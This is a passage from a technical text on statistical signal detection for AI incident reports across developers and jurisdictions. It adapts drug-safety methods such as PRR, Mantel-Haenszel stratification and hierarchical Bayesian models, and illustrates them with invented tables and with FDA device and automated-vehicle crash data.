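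The result also depends on which reports the analyst deletes. Fusaroli and colleagues removed only the statin reports that mentioned rhabdomyolysis. Doing the same with C's five reports of event X would give B a PRR of 1.78 instead of 1.6, because C's other four reports would stay in the comparator as if C never had intrusions. The difference is negligible in a database of millions of reports.

Analysts can also change the comparator. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports in a pool of similar medicines and showed no strong signal. To check whether its dominance was the reason, the researchers compared it with all reports about children in the American database and still found no strong signal. AI regulators have no larger pool of comparable reports to use for such a check.

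Narrowing the comparator can make masking worse. Fusaroli and colleagues looked at anemia after tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukemia, and found 70 reports where 23 were expected. Because leukemia itself causes anemia, they also restricted the analysis to leukemia patients. The excess disappeared, with 33 reports against an expected 36, but three other drugs linked to anemia made up a third of the restricted comparator. A table of AI incidents already resembles that restricted comparator because it contains only a few companies that build similar products.

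With so few developers, an analyst can recalculate the PRR leaving out each one in turn. For C and event X, the PRR is 5.0 without A, 6.7 without B, 6.1 without D and 5.1 without E. C meets the Evans criteria every time, so the result does not depend on any single competitor. Maignen and colleagues extend their simulation results only to databases with more than 2,000 reports. They also warn that unmasking probably adds false positives, and that analysts could repeat it until they get the answer they expect. An AI regulator should therefore publish all the leave-one-out results.

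### One developer's excess is another's deficit

The expected counts for an event add up to the number of reports of it, and so do the observed counts. The differences between them must therefore sum to zero. C has 3.5 more reports of event X than expected, and the other four developers together have 3.5 fewer:

| Developer | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
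| B | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | +3.5 |
| D | 1 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |

A's deficit is partly a consequence of C's excess, so A cannot cite it as separate evidence that its agents are safe.

With only two developers, there is just one comparison. If only A and C had filed reports, C's PRR for event X would be 6.67 and A's would be 1/6.67, or 0.15. The same table could result if C's agents break into systems unusually often, if A fails to notice when its own agents do, or if A files many unrelated reports, which would reduce the share of its reports that involve intrusions.

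This dependence weakens as the number of products grows. If reports of an event fall at random among developers in proportion to their shares of all reports, the correlation between two developers' counts is

−√[s₁s₂ / ((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂))]

The correlation is −1 when two developers file all the reports, and −0.47 for A and B in the invented table. It is −0.001 for two drugs among a thousand with equal shares, so drug analysts can usually ignore it. A regulator with five developers should interpret the five ratios for an event together.

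### Changes that affect every developer

Comparisons between developers cannot detect a problem that grows at the same pace for all of them. Suppose event Y is an agent deleting a user's files, and every developer starts giving its agents more access to files. In the second year, each developer submits twice as many reports as in the first, and event Y's share of those reports doubles.

| Developer | Event Y, year 1 | Event Y, year 2 | PRR, year 1 | PRR, year 2 |
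|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 24 | 8 of 48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 of 15 | 12 of 30 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| C | 1 of 9 | 4 of 18 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D | 1 of 7 | 4 of 14 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| E | 1 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Total | 8 of 60 | 32 of 120 | | |

Reports of deleted files have quadrupled, but every PRR is unchanged because the shares in its numerator and denominator have both doubled. O/E is also unchanged. The ROR changes slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 for B, because odds rise faster than shares.

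The regulator could use the first year as the comparator for the second. Event Y's share of all reports rose from 13% to 27%, a ratio of 2.0 with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 4.1. The interval just includes 1, so chance could explain the rise, as could a new reporting rule or a burst of publicity. The comparison would also miss a year in which every kind of harm doubled, because the shares would not change.

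American crash reports for automated vehicles show how hard it is to interpret growth in the total. In a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) presentation, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counts 148 crashes of light vehicles in 2022, 295 in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. The fleets were also growing quickly. Waymo, the largest operator, announced 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The number of crashes could therefore rise steeply while the risk per mile fell. Usage data could show whether the risk was rising or falling, which a comparison of the operators' mixes of crashes would not.

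### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on AI-enabled medical devices for years, and a few products dominate them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The four largest product codes account for 82%. (The article's text puts the share of fewer than five devices at more than 98%, which does not match its own table.)

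Most devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for only 52 of 903 devices (about 6%) in the same FDA database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives 5.2% for an earlier period.

Babic and colleagues published counts detailed enough for a disproportionality analysis of injuries. Injuries make up 42 of the glucose monitor's 275 reports (15%) and 42 of the 668 other reports, which serve as the comparator (6%). The PRR is 2.4, and both the Evans criteria and the IC flag the monitor. But almost half of the comparator reports are for the microbe system, and only three of those 319 involve an injury. Without them, injuries make up 11% of the comparator, the PRR falls to 1.4, and neither method flags the monitor.

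| | Injuries among the monitor's reports | Injuries among other reports | PRR | O/E | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 42 of 275 | 42 of 668 | 2.4 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Without the microbe system | 42 of 275 | 39 of 349 | 1.4 | 1.2 | No |

This is the reverse of masking. The flag arose mainly because a laboratory instrument that seldom injures anyone directly happened to account for a third of the reports. Small counts did not cause it, since the table has more than 900 reports. Malfunctions make up 91% of all reports, so no product's O/E for malfunctions could exceed 1.1.

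Babic and colleagues draw no conclusion about the quality of the two products with the most reports, since they had no data on how often the products were used and the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The written descriptions of incidents were more informative than the counts. Users of the glucose monitor sometimes blamed their own mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and neither of the two reports coded as deaths attributed the death to the device. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, too few to produce a statistical signal, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the people meant to receive them.

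### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. These reports come closer to what an AI regulator might receive, because a few companies must report on their own systems. Waymo accounts for 697 (84%) of the 825 incidents in a federal file described by Torque News, so its O/E cannot exceed 1.18 for any type of crash.

Waymo's share of driverless incidents depends heavily on how the analyst defines a driverless vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and focused on those up to 2024. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when nobody is in control, while its competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. If the analyst counts only "None" as driverless, Waymo has 455 of the 456 incidents, so a PRR for Waymo would compare 455 crashes with one. Including remote operators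 raises the total to 576, of which Waymo has 79%.

When one company dominates the reports, its routines can also be mistaken for a property of the technology. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that had been hit. Fleet operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared 10.3 times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

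Jang compared driverless crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, which avoids comparing Waymo with itself. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on how Jang matched the two sets of reports. For turns across another vehicle's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the automated vehicle hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit it from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Excluding the dominant operator changed this ratio only from 0.12 to 0.14, but it raised the upper end of the interval from 0.23 to 0.45. The smaller companies' crashes show the same pattern, but there are too few of them to conclude much more.

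These results describe only the mix of crashes, but for one company, mileage data also make it possible to estimate crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road safety institute funded by insurers, estimates that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Dividing the relative rates, 0.15 by 0.32, gives a share ratio of 0.47, within Jang's range. The same share ratio could also come from a very different record. If the cars had crashed three times as often as people overall, it would have meant about 40% more single-vehicle crashes per mile.

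This calculation is possible only for Waymo, because no other operator publishes its driverless mileage. The institute judged 159 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Without Zoox's mileage, outsiders can't tell whether its 10 crashes are a better record than Waymo's 89.

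## Combining counts from several jurisdictions

An analyst with too few reports from one regulator could combine them with reports from others. The simplest way is to add the tables and treat the result as one database. A more careful method, stratification, compares developers only within each jurisdiction and then averages the comparisons. The analyst can also study each jurisdiction alone and check whether the results agree. All of these methods need counts by developer and type of event. California's public summary will not name developers, so the regulators would probably have to share their tables with one another first.

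### How adding tables can create a signal

Suppose jurisdiction 1 has a broad reporting law, while jurisdiction 2 has a law that mostly captures event X, unauthorized access by an agent. (These counts are separate from the running data set.)

| | Event X among C's reports | Event X among others' reports | PRR | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction 1 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jurisdiction 2 | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
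| Both added | 11 of 30 | 14 of 100 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

Within each jurisdiction, event X makes up the same share of C's reports as of all other reports. But adding the tables gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 2.6 and a chi-square of 6.2 on 11 reports, which meets the Evans criteria.

The excess comes from where the companies file. Jurisdiction 2 supplies two-thirds of C's reports but only a tenth of the others', and half of all reports there concern event X. The combined shares are therefore

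C: (1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 36.7%

Others: (9/10 × 10%) + (1/10 × 50%) = 14%

Shrinkage does not solve this, because the prior protects against errors from small counts and this error has a different cause. The information component (IC) does fail to flag C in the combined table, but only narrowly. The 11 reports would be enough if the expected count were below about 5.3, and it is 5.8. If every cell held twice as many reports, the IC would flag C too.

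Adding tables can also hide a real excess. Suppose that in one jurisdiction, event X appears in 8 of C's 80 reports and 1 of the others' 20, and in another, it appears in 8 of C's 10 and 36 of the others' 90. C's PRR is 2 in both jurisdictions, but the combined PRR is 0.53. When combining tables removes or reverses an association, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who analyzed it in 1951.

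Drug databases contain real cases of this distortion, although Fusaroli and colleagues' examples involve patients' sex and illnesses instead of jurisdictions. In the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, insulin has 167 reports of ischemic stroke against an expected 114. Diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke, and among reports that mention diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are only 81 against an expected 166. Finasteride, which mostly men take, shows no signal for breast cancer in the whole database, with 59 reports against an expected 47. Among men alone, there are 47 reports where about one would be expected. Fusaroli and colleagues list country among the common sources of this distortion.

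If C's true PRR is the same in every jurisdiction, adding the tables does not bias the PRR as long as either C files the same share of all reports in each jurisdiction or event X makes up the same share of the other developers' reports in each. An analyst can check both conditions from the tables. AI laws make the second unlikely, because California's thresholds exclude many incidents that a European regulator would receive.

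### The Mantel-Haenszel ratio

The standard way to stratify is the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. For each jurisdiction, let a and b be C's reports of event X and of other events, c and d the same counts for the other developers, and n the total. Then

PRR (Mantel-Haenszel) = Σ[a(c + d)/n] ÷ Σ[c(a + b)/n]

where Σ means adding the figures for all the jurisdictions. The result is a weighted average of the separate PRRs, with c(a + b)/n as each jurisdiction's weight. In the example above, both sums are 0.9 + 3.33, so the ratio is 1 and the false signal disappears.

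The running data set of 60 reports can be split among three jurisdictions as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Event X among C's reports | Event X among others' reports | PRR | Chi-square | Meets Evans criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 26 | 6.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 17 | 5.7 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 4.0 | 0.04 | No |
| All added | 5 of 9 | 5 of 51 | 5.67 | 8.5 | Yes |

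The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is

(2.6 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2) = 4.25 ÷ 0.75 = 5.67

This equals the crude PRR, calculated by adding the tables together, so differences between jurisdictions do not explain C's excess. C files between 13% and 20% of the reports in each jurisdiction, so there can be little of the distortion seen in the first example. C might still monitor its agents more closely than its competitors do. It would probably do that in every jurisdiction, and stratifying by jurisdiction cannot correct for it.

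For a 95% interval, the variance of the ratio's natural logarithm is

Σ[((a + c)(a + b)(c + d) − acn) / n²] ÷ (4.25 × 0.75) = 0.257

The interval runs from 2.1 to 15.3, almost the same as the crude interval of 2.05 to 15.7, so stratification has barely reduced precision here.

Observed and expected counts are even easier to stratify. Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, calculate an expected count for each group of reports, then sum the observed and expected counts separately. In the two-jurisdiction example, C's expected counts are 1 and 10, which add up to the 11 reports observed, so O/E is 1. In the running data, the expected counts are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the original 1.5. The IC therefore stays at 1.46, and its lower limit is still just below zero.

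### Laws that cover different amounts

Averaging PRRs across jurisdictions is misleading when one law is much narrower than another. If event X makes up half of the other developers' reports, C's PRR for X cannot exceed 2, even if all of C's reports concern X. Under a law that covers only event X, every developer's PRR is exactly 1, regardless of how its agents behave.

A jurisdiction like that contains no information about C's mix of incidents, but it still affects the Mantel-Haenszel PRR. Suppose a fourth jurisdiction accepts only reports of event X and receives four from C and six from the others. It adds 2.4 to each of the sums in the numerator and denominator, and the ratio falls from 5.67 to 2.1.

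The reporting odds ratio (ROR) avoids this problem. Its Mantel-Haenszel version is

ROR (Mantel-Haenszel) = Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n)

For the original three jurisdictions, the stratified ROR is 3.8 ÷ 0.3, or 12.7, slightly above the crude ROR of 11.5. The fourth jurisdiction has no reports of other events, so b and d are 0 and it adds nothing to either sum. When reporting laws differ in breadth, the ROR is the better ratio to average.

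### Requiring agreement between jurisdictions

Analyzing each jurisdiction separately avoids averaging. In the running data, C's three PRRs are similar, all between 4.0 and 6.5, but the estimate for jurisdiction 3 is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 40. C meets the Evans criteria only in jurisdiction 1, and the IC flags it in none of the three. An analyst who required a flag in two jurisdictions would therefore drop the signal, even though the estimates agree as well as can be expected from so few reports.

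The drawback of such a rule can be quantified in advance. Suppose three regulators each have an expected count of 1.4 for some developer and event. Alone, each would need five reports for an IC signal. If they added their observed and expected counts, they would need ten reports in total, against an expected count of 4.2.

| Rule | Chance of a flag if the true ratio is 1 | Chance of a flag if the true ratio is 3 |
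|---|---|---|
| Add observed and expected counts | 1.1% | 81% |
| Flag in at least one jurisdiction | 4.2% | 79% |
| Flag in at least two | 0.06% | 37% |
| Flag in all three | 0.0003% | 7% |

These figures assume that the regulators' reports are independent and that the true ratio is the same everywhere. They also slightly overstate how well the separate analyses perform, because five reports are only just enough at an expected count of 1.4. Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most threefold excesses, which is a poor trade-off for a regulator that could check a false alarm by reading a few reports.

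Agreement rules can also reject signals for reasons unrelated to risk. In the fibrate study by Watanabe and colleagues, the ROR for the whole class was almost the same in Japan and the United States, but the IC flagged pemafibrate only in the Japanese data and bezafibrate only in the American data. A rule requiring an IC signal in both databases would have kept only fenofibrate. It would have rejected pemafibrate mainly because few countries outside Japan use the drug, so the American data contained three relevant drug-event pairs, compared with 28 in the Japanese data.

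As with pemafibrate, the products of an AI developer that operates mainly in one jurisdiction could cause a serious problem without ever producing enough reports elsewhere to confirm it.

### What drug safety studies found

Drug safety research favors analyzing subgroups separately over using stratified averages, at least in large databases. According to the European Medicines Agency, separate analysis consistently performed better in the PROTECT studies. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports this advantage for subgroups based on age and country of origin. In PROTECT's smaller databases, subgroup analysis tended to make flags more accurate but missed more known side effects.

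Averages perform worse because they hide differences between groups, as Sandberg and colleagues explain. For example, according to Fusaroli and colleagues, VigiBase has 297 reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, fewer than the expected 350. But among patients aged 75 to 86, it has 58 reports where 34 would be expected. An analyst who looked only at the combined figure would miss a risk to older patients that the drug's label now mentions.

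A later study of American reports, *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023), had similar results. Subgrouping by age produced 34.5% more signals than the crude PRR and improved both sensitivity and precision. But subgrouping was improving on a method that performed poorly in that test. Even the best c-statistic, which measures how well a score separates real side effects from other drug-event pairs, was 0.468, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

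Dividing a database also creates many more chances for error. Hopstadius and Norén (2012), in *Robust discovery of local patterns*, found that more than half the results from a simple subgroup analysis of VigiBase were spurious. They used stricter intervals and required each local association to appear in at least one more subset, such as another time period. This left 14,600 local associations, of which an estimated 2.2% were spurious. VigiBase then held more than six million reports, and a similar rule would leave almost no associations in a table of 60 reports.

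Sandberg and colleagues searched 15.4 million VigiBase reports for drug-event pairs that were overreported in one country or region but not in the whole database, with an observed-to-expected ratio at least twice as high as elsewhere. Their reviewers assessed 51 such signals for individual countries, examined one from South Korea in depth, and published none. Of 69 signals for larger regions, they published one, which concerned palpitations in Asian patients taking the diabetes drug glibenclamide. They suggested that genetic variants common in Asian populations slow the drug's breakdown.

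The reviewers rejected one country's signal because doctors there were probably monitoring the drug more closely. That kind of explanation is especially plausible for AI incident reports, because a developer usually offers much the same model everywhere, whereas patients' genes and medical care vary between countries. If C's ratio is high under one law and ordinary under another, the laws or the reporting practices are the most likely cause, although a developer can release different versions or safeguards in different places.

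For AI, then, an average loses less by hiding variation between jurisdictions, and the counts are too small to measure that variation anyway. A stratified ratio is the better main result, with each jurisdiction's counts printed beside it. (A hierarchical model offers a compromise, partial pooling, which lets each jurisdiction have its own ratio while borrowing information from the others.)

### The same incident in every jurisdiction

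Combining tables adds information only to the extent that the tables contain different incidents. Drug reports from several countries usually concern different patients and doctors, so agreement between countries is persuasive. Fusaroli and colleagues describe a signal linking the asthma drug montelukast to sensitivity to light. The effect was not reported disproportionately often for the drug, but in 2009 a strong series of 16 cases from eight countries convinced reviewers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase.

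AI regulators would mostly hear from the same few companies about the same models. At the extreme, every developer might report every incident in all three jurisdictions. If the 60 reports in the running data set described 60 separate incidents, the combined table would then have 180 reports, with every cell three times as large. C's PRR would still be 5.67. But without any new evidence, its interval would shrink from 2.05–15.7 to 3.1–10.2, the chi-square would rise from 8.5 to 31, and C would easily meet the IC criterion for a signal.

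Stratifying by jurisdiction would not reveal the copying, since the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would also be 5.67. Analyzing each jurisdiction separately would be more misleading, because the three identical tables would agree perfectly and could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

Partial copying is more likely, and it can change the ratio as well as the interval. Serious intrusions may qualify for reporting under several laws, while minor incidents qualify under only one. In the three-jurisdiction split, C's single reports of event X in jurisdictions 2 and 3 might describe intrusions also reported in jurisdiction 1. Counting each intrusion once would then leave C with three reports of event X, which would lower the PRR and remove the Evans flag, as merging repeated filings did.

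Even separate incidents may share a cause. If one faulty release leads to intrusions in three countries, the three reports are weaker evidence of a general problem with C's agents than intrusions through three unrelated flaws. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with an approximate formula for the effective number of reports:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of reports in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With clusters of three and a correlation of 0.5, 60 reports carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. If the three reports in each cluster are copies of one another, ρ is 1 and the effective number of reports is 20.

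A cluster of related reports can dominate a count even in a very large database. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, where 101 would be expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, probably because they all came from one lawsuit. Without the reports that listed all seven, the count was 67, below the expected 97.

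Overlap also weakens studies that use a second database as confirmation. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found signals for 42 drugs in American reports and 97 in VigiAccess, a public summary of VigiBase. Liu and colleagues treated the 33 drugs on both lists as high-confidence signals. But VigiBase includes reports that the American agency passes on, so many reports probably contributed to both results. Liu and colleagues do not list this overlap as a limitation, and they could not have removed it because VigiAccess publishes only totals. Pemafibrate presents a similar problem on a small scale, since its three pairs in the American data probably came from abroad, perhaps from cases already in the Japanese database.

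Regulators can avoid double counting by giving each incident a shared reference number and assigning it to one jurisdiction before combining counts. Fusaroli and colleagues similarly excluded reports filed by a country other than the one where the event occurred. The location of an AI incident is often unclear, as when a model running in one country breaks into servers in another, so regulators might instead assign it to the jurisdiction where the developer first reported it. That rule could change the mix of reports in each jurisdiction, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with a different rule.

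After this matching, the combined table may be only slightly larger than the largest table from a single jurisdiction. Combining adds the most when one law covers incidents that another misses, as happened with the Hugging Face hack.

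## Hierarchical models that share information across jurisdictions

A hierarchical model gives each jurisdiction its own reporting ratio but assumes that the ratios come from a shared distribution. In the running data, developer C has three reports of event X in jurisdiction 1 and one each in jurisdictions 2 and 3, so separate estimates for jurisdictions 2 and 3 would each rely on a single report. A single pooled estimate uses all five reports but assumes that C's true ratio is the same everywhere. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which falls between these two approaches. It moves each jurisdiction's estimate toward a common value, and the shift is larger when the jurisdiction has few reports or when the ratios seem to vary little.

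### The model line by line

For jurisdiction j, let O be the observed count, E the expected count and θ the true ratio between them. The model has four lines, in which "~" means "is drawn from":

O_j ~ Poisson(E_j × θ_j)

log θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ)

μ ~ Normal(0, 1)

τ ~ Half-normal(0.5)

The Poisson line describes how reports scatter around their average, as in the information component (IC).

The second line links the jurisdictions by assuming that their log ratios follow a bell curve with mean μ and between-group standard deviation τ. C's typical ratio is therefore e^μ. Logarithms are used so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes. About two-thirds of jurisdictions have ratios within a factor of e^τ of the typical one, which is a factor of 1.4 if τ is 0.35 and 2.7 if τ is 1.

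The last two lines are priors. The prior for μ is centered on no association and puts the typical ratio between 0.14 and 7.1 with 95% probability. The prior for τ is a bell curve cut off at zero, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. It gives τ a 50% chance of being below 0.34 and a 5% chance of being above 0.98. Both priors are only examples. With three jurisdictions, the prior for τ strongly affects the answer.

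A rough formula shows how τ controls the pooling:

estimated log θ_j ≈ w × log(O_j / E_j) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + 1/O_j)

The term 1/O_j approximates the random error in the log of a count. If τ is 0.5, a jurisdiction with 100 reports of the event gets 96% of its estimate from its own data, one with three reports gets 43%, and one with a single report gets 20%. At τ = 0, w is 0 and every jurisdiction gets the pooled estimate. As τ grows, w approaches 1 and each estimate depends almost entirely on the jurisdiction's own data. The formula is crude when a jurisdiction has only one report and fails when there are none, but the full model handles both cases.

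### A version to work by hand

Replacing the bell curve with a gamma distribution makes the arithmetic easy. With a prior mean of 1 and a shape of 2, each jurisdiction's estimate is (O + 2) / (E + 2), where O and E are its observed and expected numbers of reports.

| Jurisdiction | O | E | O/E | Estimate | Chance that ratio exceeds 1 | Chance that ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 1.79 | 85% | 34% |
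| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.30 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 57% | 14% |

This version corrects for small counts but shares no information across jurisdictions. Jurisdiction 2's estimate would be 1.30 whether jurisdiction 1 had received zero or thirty reports of event X from C. Splitting the data also strengthens the shrinkage, because the formula applies the prior separately in each jurisdiction. The same formula applied once to the combined counts gives 7 / 3.5 = 2.0, which is higher than any of the three separate estimates.

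A full model would also learn the prior from the data. As a small example, suppose the prior's shape stays at 2 and only its mean, C's typical ratio, is unknown. The analyst allows the mean five possible values from ¼ to 4 and gives most weight to those near 1. For each value, the negative binomial formula from DuMouchel's method gives the probability of the three observed counts. The analyst multiplies that probability by the value's starting weight, then rescales the five results to sum to 1. These are the new weights.

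| Typical ratio | Weight before | Probability of the counts 3, 1, 1 | Weight after | Estimate, jurisdiction 1 | Estimate, jurisdiction 2 | Estimate, jurisdiction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6.25% | 0.000014 | 0.02% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ½ | 25% | 0.00023 | 1.6% | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.0022 | 21.9% | 1.79 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.0086 | 57.9% | 2.78 | 2.31 | 2.14 |
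| 4 | 6.25% | 0.0111 | 18.6% | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Weighted average | | | | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.15 |

The row for a typical ratio of 1 repeats the fixed-prior estimates. But a typical ratio of 2 fits the counts much better, so it gets most of the weight and all three estimates rise. Each jurisdiction's estimate now also depends on the other jurisdictions' counts. If jurisdiction 1 had received none of these reports instead of three, with the same expected count, jurisdiction 2's estimate would fall from 2.33 to 1.61.

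The estimates are also closer together than the raw ratios, which ranged from 2.5 to 3.75. All the estimates are below the pooled ratio of 3.33 because the starting weights favor a typical ratio near 1, and five reports are too few to outweigh them.

### Computing the posterior and reading it

In the four-line model τ is unknown too, so there are five unknowns: μ, τ and the three ratios. Their joint posterior is proportional to the product of all the lines:

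Π [Poisson(O_j | E_j θ_j) × Normal(log θ_j | μ, τ)] × prior(μ) × prior(τ)

The averages of this product have no simple formula, so software draws samples from it. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk through combinations of the five unknowns and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the sampled values of θ₁ is the estimate for jurisdiction 1.

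The walk can get stuck when τ is close to zero, because the three ratios must then be almost identical, which leaves little room to move. Writing log θ_j as μ + τz_j, where z_j has a standard normal distribution, usually solves this. *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) includes the choice of such parameterizations in its practical guidance on hierarchical models for safety assessment. Analysts should also run several walks from different starting points and check that they agree.

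The most useful output is the exceedance probability, which is the probability that a ratio exceeds a stated value. To calculate it, the analyst divides the number of samples above that value by the total number of samples, as described in *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data*, a study of health surveys in Chile. The probabilities for the version with a learned mean are as follows.

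| | Chance that ratio exceeds 1 | Chance that ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction 1 | 94% | 65% |
| Jurisdiction 2 | 81% | 48% |
| Jurisdiction 3 | 78% | 44% |

The estimate of 2.73 for jurisdiction 1 is not firm evidence of a large excess, because the table gives about one chance in three that the true ratio is 2 or less. Epidemiologists who map disease use such probabilities to decide which areas have a raised risk. *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* defines a rule that flags an area if the probability that its relative risk exceeds a threshold R₀ is greater than a cutoff c. The usual IC rule is a special case with R₀ = 1 and c = 97.5%, and C would not meet it in any of the three jurisdictions.

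A regulator considering its own inquiry needs the ratio for its jurisdiction, while regulators considering a joint inquiry would look at C's typical ratio. In the small example, the probability that C's typical ratio is 2 or more was 31% before the counts came in and 77% after.

### What exchangeability requires

The model's second line is justified only if the jurisdictions are exchangeable. This means that the joint prior for the ratios stays the same when their labels are swapped. For any three values a, b and c,

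p(θ₁ = a, θ₂ = b, θ₃ = c) = p(θ₁ = b, θ₂ = c, θ₃ = a)

and likewise for every other ordering. In practice, before seeing the counts, the analyst must know nothing that would suggest a higher ratio in one jurisdiction than in another. The true ratios may still differ, even by a lot. But if the analyst does know something relevant, the model has to include it.

Reporting laws fail this test when their thresholds differ widely. Suppose that under each of two laws, C files 15% of reports, and the odds that a report concerns event X are five times as high for C as for other developers. Under a broad law where event X makes up 10% of the other developers' reports, C's O/E would be 2.6. Under a narrow law where it makes up 60%, C's O/E would be 1.4. An analyst who has read both laws can predict which ratio will be lower, so the two ratios aren't exchangeable even if C's agents behave identically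 under both.

The fourth jurisdiction described earlier accepts only reports of event X, so it contains no information about C. But the model treats C's four observed reports there, against four expected, as good evidence of an ordinary ratio. In the small example, this would wrongly lower the estimates for the first three jurisdictions from 2.73, 2.33 and 2.15 to 2.55, 2.11 and 1.96.

The same problem arises when the model shares information among developers of very different sizes. The larger a developer's share of all reports, the more its observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is pulled toward 1. An excess of reports for one developer also lowers the other developers' ratios. The model assumes that the ratios vary independently around their mean, but they don't when one developer files a large share of the reports.

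Large companies also have more influence on the common mean. If τ is 0, a developer with 100 reports of an event counts 50 times as much as one with two reports. If τ is 0.5, it counts about three times as much. When the ratios seem similar, the estimate of τ is small, so a start-up's estimate depends largely on reports about the biggest laboratories, which may sell different products and have many more staff looking for incidents.

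Using odds ratios in place of O/E removes the arithmetic part of the problem, as it does with stratified averages. The analyst models the log odds that a report concerns event X, with a separate baseline for each jurisdiction, and lets C's log odds ratio vary across jurisdictions around a common mean. However, odds ratios are noisier. C's odds ratios in the three jurisdictions are 23, 8 and 7, and moving one report would change any of them considerably.

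Differences in detection and in what developers choose to report remain. One remedy is to add a known feature to the model, such as whether a law is broad or narrow, so that only jurisdictions of the same kind need to be exchangeable. Another is to share information only among similar groups. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) does this for clinical trials, using five characteristics to score the trials' similarity. Nearly all the resulting intervals were shorter than those from separate Poisson estimates. But both remedies need enough groups to compare. With three jurisdictions, a broad-versus-narrow term would leave at least one alone in its category.

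### Developers, event types and jurisdictions together

The model so far covers one developer and one event type. A regulator scanning the whole table could fit all the cells at once with crossed effects, so called because every developer can appear with every event type in every jurisdiction. For developer d, event type e and jurisdiction j,

log(average count) = baseline_j + developer_dj + event_ej + pair_de + local_dej

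The baseline reflects how many reports a jurisdiction receives, and the developer and event terms reflect how those reports divide among companies and among kinds of harm. Together, these three terms serve as the expected count. The pair term is the signal the regulator wants: a developer's excess of one kind of event in every jurisdiction where that developer files. The local term allows that excess to be larger or smaller in one jurisdiction. The pair terms and the local terms each come from a normal distribution centered on zero, and the standard deviation of the local terms corresponds to τ.

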